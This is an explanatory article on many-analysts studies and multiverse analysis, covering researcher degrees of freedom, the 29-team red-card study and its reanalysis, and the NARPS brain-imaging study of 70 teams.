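# Many-Analysts Studies and Multiverse Analysis: How Much Results Depend on the Analyst

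## Why the same data can give different answers

In a many-analysts study, several teams independently analyse the same data to answer the same question, and the organisers measure how much their answers differ. Researchers have run such studies in psychology, brain imaging, sociology, finance and economics. In an early and much-cited case, 29 teams disagreed about whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. A related method, multiverse analysis, needs only one team, which runs all the analyses it could defend and reports all the results. Researchers use both methods to try to find out how much a published result depends on the data and how much on the analyst's choices.

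Analysts can get different answers from the same data without anyone making a mistake. Turning raw data into a published result requires a series of decisions for which good practice allows more than one option, and competent people choose differently.

### From a raw file to a reported number

Suppose a city offers free maths tutoring to its fifteen-year-olds and wants to know whether it raised their exam marks. Its data file has one row for each of 2,000 pupils, with columns for school, age, sex, family income, last year's mark, tutoring sessions attended and this year's mark on each exam topic. Pupils chose whether to sign up, so those who did may already have differed from the rest. The analyst will therefore want control variables, which are characteristics the analysis holds constant. The usual tool is a regression, which estimates the gap in marks between tutored and untutored pupils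 who match on those characteristics.

Before any number comes out, the analyst has to settle at least this much:

| Choice | Defensible options | Paths so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | keep every pupil; drop those who changed school during the year; drop those and also pupils who missed part of the exam | 3 |
| Meaning of "tutored" | signed up; attended at least ten sessions | 6 |
| Meaning of "mark" | whole exam; only the topics the tutors taught | 12 |
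| Control variables | last year's mark alone; with family income; with age and sex; with all of these | 48 |
| Model | ordinary regression; regression that compares pupils only within the same school; regression that gives extreme marks less weight | 144 |

Each row is a fork, an analytic choice with two or more defensible options. Choosing one option at every fork gives a specification, which yields one estimate. Even with this small file and simple question, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 144 specifications. Each added fork multiplies the total, so ten forks with two options each give 1,024 specifications and twenty give more than a million.

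The analyst must also choose how to run the statistical test. It can treat the 2,000 pupils as independent of one another, or allow for the likelihood that pupils in one school resemble each other. In an ordinary regression, this choice changes only the uncertainty around the estimated gap, not the gap itself, but it can determine whether the result is statistically significant. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, a 2023 paper, includes a real example in which a regression relating errors in psychology papers to whether their authors had shared their data was run in 32 specifications. All 16 that used one method of computing the uncertainty passed the usual test of significance, compared with 8 of the 16 that used the other method.

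Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named such choices researcher degrees of freedom in *False-Positive Psychology*. They looked through roughly 30 articles in one psychology journal to see how researchers had handled outliers in reaction times. Some discarded responses faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and others discarded the fastest 2.5%. Cut-offs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so an analyst can justify any of them.

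### What the numbers mean

Suppose tutored pupils score 2.05 marks higher than other pupils under one specification of the tutoring analysis. That gap is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference or association is. To compare effects across studies that use different scales, researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. With a standard deviation of 15 marks, this effect is about 0.14 standard deviations.

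For yes-or-no outcomes, many analysts report an odds ratio instead. If 60% of tutored pupils pass, their odds of passing are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 50% of the other pupils pass, their odds are 50 to 50, or 1. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Tutored pupils here are 1.2 times as likely to pass (60% divided by 50%), not 1.5 times.

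A different sample of 2,000 pupils would have produced a somewhat different gap even if tutoring worked in the same way. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample. If it is 1.00 mark, the 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.09 to 4.01. If the analyst repeated the study on many new samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value, provided the specification is right. The interval does not include any variation in the estimate across the 143 other specifications.

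The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero and the model's assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. People often misdescribe the p-value as the probability that the result arose by chance. The statistician Andrew Gelman corrects this error in a 2019 blog post, though a similar one appears in *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, a 2014 *American Scientist* article he co-wrote.

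Finally, analysts may differ in their estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. "The effect of tutoring" is too vague to be an estimand. Two possible estimands are the average effect of signing up, across all the city's fifteen-year-olds, and the effect of ten or more sessions on the pupils who attended them. Which one an analyst estimates depends on how they define "tutored". Two analysts who define it differently may both be right, because they have answered different questions, and this may explain some of the disagreement in many-analysts studies.

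### Why counting significant results misleads

Suppose two specifications differ only in whether the analyst kept the pupils who changed school. Keeping them gives an estimate of 2.05 marks and dropping them gives 1.88, with a standard error of 1.00 in both cases. The p-values are 0.04 and 0.06, so a tally of significant results would count the first analysis as finding an effect and the second as not finding one. But the estimates differ by only 0.17 marks, about a sixth of a standard error, and the confidence intervals (0.09 to 4.01, and −0.08 to 3.84) are nearly the same.

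This problem extends well beyond results close to the significance threshold, as Gelman argues in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). A p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone reads as no effect, corresponds to an estimate 1.28 standard errors from zero; a p-value of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence, corresponds to 2.81. If the two estimates came from identical experiments on separate samples, the difference between them would be only 1.1 times its standard error, well within what chance produces. But two analyses of the same data share most of their sampling error, so a jump from 0.2 to 0.005 between them would point to the analysts' choices.

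Tallies of significant results can also hide disagreement. Estimates of 2.1 and 9 marks, each with a standard error of 1, both count as significant, though they'd lead a city to very different budget decisions. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) criticized the use of significance tallies in a prominent study of immigration and social policy. When a study reports the estimates themselves, their spread better shows how much the analysts disagreed.

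### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers have used "reproducibility," "robustness," and "replicability" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. For example, the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, ran "reproducibility projects" that collected new data. The center's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes the three terms. Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same data, ideally with the original code. Testing its robustness means investigating the same question with the same data but other justifiable analyses. Replicating it means investigating the same question with independent data. Many-analysts studies and multiverse analyses test robustness.

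A finding can pass one check and fail another. In the tutoring example, a colleague who reruns the original code should get 2.05 marks again, even if the specification was odd. All 144 specifications could also show a gap that doesn't appear among next year's pupils.

SCORE, a programme that checked published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, tested both reproduction with the original data and replication with new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the researchers could obtain data for only 24% of 600 papers. They ran reproduction tests on 143 papers and got at least approximately the original result for 74% of them, and precisely that result for 54%. The approximate rate was 91% when they had both the data and the code. It fell to 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public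 sources, presumably because rebuilding it involves choices that the original authors made but did not describe. Replication with new data succeeded for 49% of 164 papers, by a criterion that relies on statistical significance. Across the programme, the measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

### How the problem got its names

Economists argued about this well before psychologists did. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the one they liked. His example was the death penalty. An ordinary regression on 1950 murder rates from 44 American states suggested that each execution deterred about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables belonged in the equation, and computed the most extreme estimates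 each could reach by manipulating the variables they considered doubtful. For two of them, every estimate showed executions deterring murder. The other three could find either a decrease or an increase in murders. Across all five, estimates ranged from 28.66 fewer murders per execution to 12.37 more.

Those are outer limits, because Leamer searched for the combinations of variables that pushed the estimate furthest. Real analysts' estimates would probably have been closer together. But his conclusion depended only on the change of sign. He argued that an inference is too fragile to believe if minor changes in assumptions can reverse it. He wanted researchers to report the whole mapping from assumptions to results, which is close to what a multiverse analysis does.

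Leamer also explained why more data would not help. He split the uncertainty of an estimate into two parts, S + M, where S is the familiar sampling uncertainty and M is the uncertainty over whether the model is right. S shrinks as the sample grows, but M does not, and the data contain no information about M's size. He compared this to a room of volunteers measuring a coin's width with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but the rulers would be just as crude. Economists took up only part of his advice. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke write that checking alternative specifications had a useful but modest effect, and that later progress came mostly from better research design.

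Simmons and colleagues showed how the same freedom affects significance tests. They simulated data with no effect, 15,000 samples at a time, and gave a hypothetical researcher some common options. At the 0.05 threshold, a single fixed test should produce a false positive, a significant result where no effect exists, 5% of the time. The option to choose between two outcome measures or their average alone raised the rate to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% with only the option to add ten participants per group after a first look at the results, 11.7% with only flexibility in controlling for gender, and 12.6% with only the option to drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four combined, it was 60.7%.

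They also ran an experiment with real people. Twenty students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040). The song couldn't have caused this difference. The fuller account of the same experiment includes a third song, 34 participants, about a dozen other questions and a check of the results after roughly every ten people. The result also depended on controlling for the age of the participants' fathers, and without that control, p was 0.33.

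The 60.7% applies to a researcher who tries everything and reports whatever works. Doing this on purpose is p-hacking, though Simmons and colleagues thought that most researchers who do it are fooling themselves rather than their readers. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis in good faith. If y is the data, φ the analyst's choices and T(y; φ) the resulting test, then a researcher who preregisters (records the plan in advance) fixes φ before seeing y. A researcher who fishes for a result computes T for many values of φ and picks the best. Gelman and Loken had in mind T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details the researcher chose after looking at the data and would have chosen differently if the data had been different. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*,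 gives the simple example of an analyst who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would have left it alone if it had not been.

Two 2013 papers in the same journal show how natural an analytic choice can feel to the researchers making it. One reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other, on fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Each team found a statistically significant result with its own window. Gelman and Loken accepted the first team's word that it had not searched the data for a significant result. They argued that if red had also been common early in the cycle, the team could have used the other paper's window and cited a respectable precedent for it.

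Gelman and Loken argue that the analyses researchers never ran still matter, because a p-value by definition concerns data that did not occur. What a researcher would have done with such data is therefore part of the calculation. A researcher can insist that the analysis would have been the same whatever the data showed, but nobody can check this without a preregistered plan. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that the problem is less serious when effects are large and measurements are precise; they were criticizing small, noisy studies.

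Many-analysts studies remove most of the motive for p-hacking, because the organisers publish every team's answer, whether or not it is significant. They also give the teams a finished dataset, which rules out tricks such as collecting more data until the result looks right. Differences between the teams' answers therefore mostly reflect honest disagreement rather than p-hacking.

In ordinary research that disagreement stays invisible because most datasets only ever have one analyst, as the biostatistician Leek points out in *The analyst is a random variable*. Researchers can make it visible by recruiting many teams to analyse the same data, which shows what analysts actually choose but takes a lot of people's time. Alternatively, one team can run many analyses itself, which covers far more combinations of choices, but only choices that team has thought of.

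## The red-card study of 29 teams

Football referees give a red card for serious offences such as a violent tackle or spitting at an opponent. The player is sent off, and his team plays on with one man fewer. Referees have a good deal of discretion over what counts as serious, so prejudice could affect their decisions. In *Many analysts, one dataset* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams of volunteers used the same data to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

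### The data and the procedure

The organisers got their data from a sports statistics company. The file covers 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and the 3,147 referees those players had met in their careers up to June 2014. Each of its 146,028 rows pairs one player with one referee and records the number of matches they shared and the number of yellow and red cards the referee gave the player. The file also includes the player's height, weight and usual position, and the referee's country. It is public, and researchers have since given it to AI agents too.

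Two raters who did not know the research question judged skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 of the players. They placed each player on a five-point scale from very light to very dark, and they agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92). The organisers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so the effect sizes compare the lightest category with the darkest.

Seventy-seven researchers expressed interest, 33 teams submitted a first analysis, and 29 teams, with 61 members, stayed to the end. These members worked in psychology, economics, statistics, sociology and several other fields, and 38 had doctorates.

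Each team first analysed the data independently and reported its results only to the organisers. The organisers then circulated descriptions of the methods without the results, and each team received comments and a rating from about five others on average. Teams could then revise their analyses, and several did. After the teams had submitted their final reports, everyone saw all the results and debated them by email. Finally, analysts familiar with a technique reviewed other teams' use of it in more detail, checking for seven possible problems, such as ignoring the number of games played or treating repeated observations of one player as independent. The organisers thought that sharing methods should, if anything, have made the analyses more similar.

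### What the teams found

The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to get more red cards, and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. All the teams accounted for the number of games, but they used 21 different combinations of other control variables. Only one of these variables, the player's position, appeared in more than half of the analyses.

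The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who later reanalysed the data, calculated that a player gets a red card in about 0.43% of his games, or 4.3 per 1,000. If that is roughly the rate for the lightest-skinned players, the median odds ratio of 1.31 implies 5.6 per 1,000 for the darkest-skinned. That is one extra red card in about 750 games, or about twenty seasons for a player who never misses a league match. The lowest estimate implies 3.8 red cards per 1,000 games for the darkest-skinned players, and the highest implies 12.5. Because red cards are so rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of probabilities, so "about 30% more likely" is a fair reading of the median.

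The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, deserve little weight because their confidence intervals reached up to 11.47 and 78.66. The team with the wider interval did not claim a significant effect. The lowest estimate came from the only team that gave every referee a separate baseline. The type of model also made some difference. The median estimate was 1.34 for the 15 teams that used logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, and 1.21 for the six that used linear models. Some of that gap may come from the formulas the organisers used to convert linear results into odds ratios.

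### Beliefs, expertise and rated quality

The study found little evidence that analysts' expectations shaped their results. When the team leaders registered, the organisers asked them how likely they thought it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. The correlation between their answers and their final odds ratios was 0.14. When the leaders were asked again at the end of the project, after seeing everyone's results, the correlation was 0.41, which suggests that the results shaped the beliefs more than the reverse. With only 29 teams, though, the confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior beliefs could still have had a moderate influence.

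Expertise did not explain much of the variation in results either. The organisers sorted teams by academic rank, statistics teaching and methodological publications. Among the nine more expert teams, 78% found a significant effect and the median odds ratio was 1.39. Among the rest, the figures were 68% and 1.30. The estimates were about equally scattered in both groups.

The median odds ratio was 1.31 among teams whose methods their peers had rated highly and 1.28 among the others. The later, more detailed ratings were also unrelated to the size of the estimates. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that low-quality analyses did not account for the disagreement.

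But good analyses might agree with each other more than bad ones do, without giving higher or lower estimates. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, found this pattern when they sorted the teams by how much confidence their peers had in them. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.01 among teams with the top score of 5, and 0.51 among those that scored 3 or less.

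Part of that contrast comes from the outliers. The upper ends of the low-scoring teams' confidence intervals had a standard deviation of 21.41, which is possible only if the group included the team whose interval reached 78.66. The organisers had measured scatter by a typical distance from the median, which a couple of extreme values hardly affect, and by that measure well-rated teams were no closer together than the others. The agreement among the top-scoring teams is harder to dismiss. In an exploratory analysis in their supplement, the organisers saw something similar, with the best-rated approaches giving odds ratios of around 1.40 whether teams used few covariates or many. This seems at odds with the claim that quality explained nothing, though the organisers wanted to see it confirmed in a larger sample before relying on it.

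### The dispute over club and league

One of the teams' disagreements concerned a mismatch in the data file. The file lists each player's club and league at the time the organisers collected the data, but it counts red cards from his whole career. For a player who moved from Spain to England in 2013, the file therefore attaches an English club and league to every red card he got in Spain.

The organisers had included club and league only to help identify players, but had not labelled them that way, and some teams used them as covariates. The organisers warned everyone about this after the first round, but ten teams still kept one or both variables. During the email debate, the leader of another team did a quick reanalysis and found that these variables might have made some of the results non-significant.

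The organisers then asked the ten teams to rerun their models without club and league. The estimates moved closer together, and the median odds ratio rose from 1.25 to 1.32, equivalent to a rise from about 5.4 to 5.7 red cards per 1,000 games. But for at least one team, the effect of skin tone was significant only when its baseline model left out club.

The organisers let each team choose which version to submit. One of the analysts, Daniel Molden, objected so strongly that the paper records his dissent in a footnote. He argued that about 150 to 200 players per league move every year, so a single year's club and league cannot describe a dataset that spans many years. He thought using them was a major mistake, not a defensible choice.

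Molden seems to be right. Some clubs may teach a more aggressive style of play, which could produce a gap in red cards without any bias among referees. Controlling for this would require knowing which club a player was with when he got the card, and the file does not contain that. Auspurg and Brüderl describe a second problem, which would remain even with accurate club records. Top clubs may prefer players who avoid red cards, so a player's disciplinary record may partly determine his club. If those clubs also discriminate by skin colour, club is what statisticians call a collider, and comparing players within the same club could distort the difference the analyst wants to measure.

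So some of the variation in a many-analysts study may come from choices that a good argument can rule out. In *Many analyses*, the statistician Tim Morris sets three conditions for a useful sensitivity analysis, meaning an alternative analysis that checks how far a result can be trusted. It must target the same estimand as the original, it must be able to give a different answer, and if the two answers differ, there must be some doubt about which to believe. Anyone who accepts Molden's argument has no such doubt about club and league. Morris, crediting Auspurg and Brüderl, notes that many-analysts studies don't necessarily meet the first condition either.

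### Did the teams answer the same question?

Auspurg and Brüderl published their reanalysis in 2021. They argued that the organisers' question was too vague, and that the teams had in fact answered at least four questions:

- Do darker-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason? This calls for a simple comparison without covariates.
- Do referees treat darker-skinned players more harshly when all else is equal? This is a question about discrimination, and it calls for covariates such as the player's position.
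- Which variables best predict red cards, and is skin tone one of them?
- What turns up if one tries something unusual? Some teams seem to have thought that a crowd of analysts needed a few unorthodox ones.

The first two correspond to different equations. In both, Y is whether the player gets a red card, X is his skin tone and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained:

Y = α + βX + ε

Y = α + β\*X + γW + δZ + ε

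W stands for characteristics that happen to go with skin tone, such as age. Auspurg and Brüderl note that dark-skinned players have entered European leagues in growing numbers in recent years. Z stands for legitimate reasons why players with different skin tones might get different numbers of cards, such as position. If darker-skinned players played in defence more often and defenders got more red cards, β would include the resulting difference but β\* would not.

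The teams' emails show that they read the question differently. Kummerfeld and Jones quote one team that took it to be about red cards given "solely because they have darker skin". Another team wanted a purely descriptive result and thought the reason a player got more cards did not matter, so it refused to add the player's position as a covariate even after reviewers suggested doing so. The organisers conceded in their supplement that the question had not made clear whether to use covariates.

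Many of the teams' reports were too unclear for Auspurg and Brüderl to sort the teams by question and compare them, so they chose the second question, on discrimination, and ran every analysis they considered reasonable for it. They converted the file into 371,813 player-games from 1,551 players and used logistic regression throughout. They excluded the number of goals a player had scored, because a player who has been sent off has less time to score. They allowed three treatments each for age, height and weight (leave it out, assume a straight-line relationship or allow a curve), three for position (leave it out, or use 12 or 5 categories), three for the player's setting (club, country or neither) and two for his share of victories (include it or leave it out). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 specifications.

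| Set of estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| Ten teams that clearly studied discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 specifications | 1.28 | 0.06 |

All 486 estimates of the odds ratio were above 1, and they clustered near 1.2 and 1.3. Including the club again had more influence than any other choice, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average.

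The fall in standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06 overstates how much a clearer question would reduce the spread of results. The two outlying teams account for most of the 0.45. If the other 27 averaged about 1.3, their standard deviation was only around 0.2. Auspurg and Brüderl also acknowledge that the 486 specifications, which came from one pair of researchers using one type of model, leave out some of the ways real teams differ, including coding errors. But they report that Young and Stewart got a very similar distribution from an independent multiverse analysis with many more types of model.

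Some of the 486 specifications pose a more awkward problem for their explanation because they have no covariates. As Auspurg and Brüderl themselves point out, these specifications answer the first question, about the raw gap, and not the second, about discrimination. Yet their estimates fall within the same narrow range. In these data, then, the choice between the two questions makes little difference to the odds ratio. Most of the teams' disagreement must have come from other things, such as unusual methods, unsuitable models and perhaps mistakes. Auspurg and Brüderl would put some of these under their fourth question, but using an unusual method is not the same as choosing a different estimand.

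The ten teams in the middle row are probably the better guide, because they were real analysts who made their own choices. But Auspurg and Brüderl picked them after the results were known, and teams that state their question clearly may be more careful in other ways.

Other many-analysts studies are consistent with the idea that vague questions increase disagreement, but they do not prove it. Van Dongen and colleagues gave teams specific questions and simple data, and all the teams reached similar conclusions, but Kummerfeld and Jones note that those teams also included internationally known experts. In a follow-up to the red-card project, analysts had to decide how to measure variables such as academic status. Silberzahn and colleagues report that its results were far more dispersed, with some significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis.

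### Consistent estimates can still mislead

Even the 486 similar estimates might not reflect bias by referees, because they could all be missing the same variable. The file does not include players' minutes on the pitch or how often they committed fouls. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that a missing variable correlated at 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect non-significant. They thought such variables probably existed, and that better data would probably show no racial bias. They also found that darker-skinned players got fewer yellow cards, which is hard to reconcile with a general prejudice among referees.

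However, a small change in the estimate could have removed its significance. The estimate in this test was 1.29 with a p-value of 0.019, so a fall to roughly 1.24 would have been enough, and most of the gap would still be unexplained. The original analysts were also cautious about causes. In the final survey, the statement with the most support, at 78%, was that the effect was positive and its mechanism unknown.

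### What remains of the original conclusion

The organisers do not appear to have published a formal reply to Auspurg and Brüderl. The closest is *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Silberzahn, Uhlmann and Brian Nosek, the red-card project's supervisor. It advises that a more specific question limits analysts' freedom, while a less specific one is better for exploring how researchers differ in turning a question into an analysis. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, accept that the spread shrinks a great deal when only analyses with the same estimand are counted, and that this matters if the aim is to learn about referees. They similarly argue, however, that differences in estimands are themselves a finding if the aim is to learn how researchers work.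 Auspurg and Brüderl promote many-analysts studies in a later paper and recommend ways to improve them, according to *New Publication*, a notice from their research group, Quantitative Social Research.

Much of the variation in this study looks avoidable, although Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation "may be difficult to avoid, even by experts with honest intentions". The organisers could have labelled club and league properly and specified whether they wanted the raw gap or the effect of discrimination. A journal's reviewers would probably have questioned an estimate whose confidence interval ran to 78.66, whereas teams in the project were free to ignore their reviewers. Auspurg and Brüderl add that many teams said they would never have submitted their analysis to a journal.

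The analyst still matters once those problems are removed, but less than the headline range suggests. One fairly typical team reported an odds ratio of 1.39 with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.75, which implies a standard error of about 0.16. The standard deviation of the estimates from the ten teams that clearly studied discrimination was 0.10. Combining the two would increase that team's uncertainty by only about a fifth, so the usual confidence interval would have understated the uncertainty only modestly.

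Of the 29 teams, 69% found a significant effect, as did 68% of Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 specifications. Narrowing the question brought the estimates much closer together but left that share almost unchanged, because an odds ratio near 1.3 is only a little over two standard errors from no effect in these data. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration would not have removed the split over significance either, since the teams could have registered different plans. They advise researchers who don't have many other analysts to run a multiverse analysis or a specification curve, a related way of showing the results of many analyses at once.

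## The NARPS brain-imaging study of 70 teams

Brain scans require many more analysis steps than the red-card data, which came as a plain table, so analysts have more chances to diverge. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured this divergence in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, the main paper from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS). They gave 70 teams the same scans and asked each team nine yes-or-no questions. They also collected the brain maps behind the answers, which let them look for the stage at which the teams diverged.

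### From a scan to a yes or no

Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures each one repeatedly while a person does a task. The NARPS voxels were about 2 mm across, and each run of the task produced 453 images, one per second.

The images first need preprocessing. Because people move their heads and their brains differ in shape, the analyst corrects for movement and stretches each brain to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel refers to roughly the same place in everyone. Most analysts also smooth the images by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which reduces noise but blurs small structures. The analyst chooses how much to smooth, and the NARPS teams' choices ranged from no smoothing to a width of 9 mm.

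Next, the analyst fits a separate regression model at each voxel, relating the signal over time to events in the task, such as the size of a possible win. Combining the results across participants gives each voxel a z-value, the number of standard errors between the estimated effect and zero. The z-values for the whole brain make up an unthresholded map.

Such a map has more than 100,000 voxels, so a test at the usual 0.05 level would mark about 5,000 of them as active even if the task affected none. Analysts therefore set a stricter cut-off, which is called correction for multiple comparisons, and blank out every voxel that falls short to produce a thresholded map. If the question is about a particular region, they must also decide where its borders are.

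Neuroscientists call a specification a pipeline. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) created 24 pipelines by varying only the software package, the smoothing, the number of head-movement variables and one detail of the blood-flow model.

### The gambling task and the answers

In the scanner, the 108 participants accepted or rejected gambles, each with a 50% chance of winning one sum and a 50% chance of losing another. For half of them, the "equal indifference" group, the possible losses were half the size of the possible gains. For the "equal range" group, gains and losses came from the same scale. Earlier studies had used one design or the other, and they disagreed about whether the regions that respond to gains also respond to losses, or whether losses involve regions tied to negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

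The organisers recruited teams through social media and a conference, and 69 of the 70 teams that finished had already published fMRI research. Each team received the raw scans and an optional preprocessed version, and had up to 100 days. The organisers asked teams only to analyse the whole brain as they would in their own laboratory and to decide by their own criteria whether the data supported each hypothesis.

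No two teams used the same pipeline. The table shows how many teams answered yes, along with forecasts from two prediction markets that the organisers ran before releasing any results. The vmPFC (ventromedial prefrontal cortex) is an area low in the front of the brain, and the ventral striatum is a small structure deep inside the brain.

| Hypothesis | Teams answering yes | Forecast by team members | Forecast by outsiders |
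|---|---|---|---|
| 1. vmPFC activity rises with gains (equal indifference) | 37.1% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| 2. vmPFC activity rises with gains (equal range) | 21.4% | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| 3. Ventral striatum activity rises with gains (equal indifference) | 22.9% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| 4. Ventral striatum activity rises with gains (equal range) | 32.9% | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| 5. vmPFC activity falls with losses (equal indifference) | 84.3% | 95.2% | 68.6% |
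| 6. vmPFC activity falls with losses (equal range) | 32.9% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 7. Amygdala activity rises with losses (equal indifference) | 5.7% | 7.3% | 56.3% |
| 8. Amygdala activity rises with losses (equal range) | 5.7% | 27.4% | 58.4% |
| 9. Amygdala responds more to losses in the equal range group | 5.7% | 18.8% | 47.6% |

Across the nine hypotheses, an average of 20% of teams gave the minority answer. The maximum is 50%, so the organisers placed the result about midway between full agreement and random answers. A different set of hypotheses could easily have produced a much higher or lower average, since the figure was 6% for the three about the amygdala and 29% for the five on which between 21.4% and 37.1% of teams answered yes.

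The teams do not seem to have expected this much disagreement. When they rated how similar their result was to the other teams' results on a scale from 1 to 10, the median rating was 7 or 8 for every hypothesis.

### Similar maps, opposite verdicts

For hypothesis 1, 50 of the 64 teams with usable unthresholded maps formed a cluster, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of maps. These teams largely agreed about where in the brain the effect was stronger or weaker, yet 38% of them answered yes to the hypothesis and 62% answered no.

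As in the tutoring example, a threshold can produce this split by itself. Suppose a region has only five voxels and the cut-off is a z-value of 3.1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 | Anything above 3.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Team B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | No |
| Team C | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |

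Teams A and B rank the voxels in the same order and never differ by more than 0.3, but they give opposite answers. Teams B and C give the same answer, although B has nearly as much evidence of an effect as A, and C has none. The same can happen whenever a cut-off converts a score into a yes-or-no result, as when an AI system's answers are graded against a pass mark.

*Go Figure*, an article about images in neuroscience, illustrates B and C's problem with a set of maps that would have very different biological implications but look identical once the software blanks out everything below the threshold. The article favours fading weaker results gradually instead of hiding them.

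The NARPS teams' thresholded maps had little in common. For hypothesis 1, the number of voxels that passed the threshold ranged from 0 to 118,181. Among voxels active in at least one map of a pair, the typical overlap was between 0% and 6%, depending on the hypothesis. Pairs of maps typically agreed on at least 93% of all voxels, but mostly because both were blank there.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested whether the teams' different cut-offs and region borders explained their disagreement. They applied one cut-off and one set of borders to all 64 maps, and the answers varied about as much as before. By their measure, the average minority is 19% under this common rule, compared with 20% in the teams' reports. It is about 25% under a second common rule, which controls the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared active. In the example above, A and B also disagree despite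 sharing a cut-off.

The choice of rule still greatly affected the results for individual hypotheses. For hypothesis 2, 39% of the maps had an active voxel in the region under the first rule and 77% under the second, while only 21% of the teams had answered yes.

Thresholds do not explain all of the disagreement, because the teams' maps differed too. Across all pairs of teams, the average correlation between their maps was only about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the hypothesis. A whole-brain correlation is also a poor measure of agreement within a region as small as the ventral striatum, which covered 173 voxels. For hypothesis 6, teams' answers largely matched the way their maps clustered. Of the 47 teams in the largest cluster, 17% answered yes, compared with 83% of the 12 teams in another.

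### Pooling maps that share their data

If similar maps end up on both sides of a cut-off, it makes sense to combine them before applying the cut-off. The usual formulas for combining studies in a meta-analysis assume that each study has its own data. But all the maps for hypothesis 1 came from the same 54 people, so their errors are largely the same.

Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, worked out what goes wrong. Let m be the average z-value of K teams at one voxel. A standard formula for independent studies gives a combined value of

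Z = m√K

If every pair of maps has a correlation of ρ, the correct value is

Z = m√K / √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With 20 teams, an average z of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the usual formula gives 4.47, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The corrected formula gives 1.11, which is weak evidence. Adding more teams hardly helps, because the corrected result can never exceed 1.12 with these values. In simulations with no real effect, Lefort-Besnard and colleagues found that the usual formula produced far too many false positives, while the corrected one kept them at about the intended 5%.

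The NARPS organisers' own meta-analysis accounted for the fact that the teams had all analysed the same data. It found significant activity somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except 9, and it supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6 in particular. For three of those four, at least two-thirds of the teams had answered no, so a majority vote would have rejected effects that the pooled maps supported. Hypothesis 1 had more yes answers than any of those three, but the pooled map showed no significant voxels in the brain region it concerned.

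The pooled map makes the NARPS data look more informative than the teams' answers suggest. But it is a consensus about one set of scans, so it cannot show that the effects would appear in other people. If most pipelines share a flaw, the map has it too.

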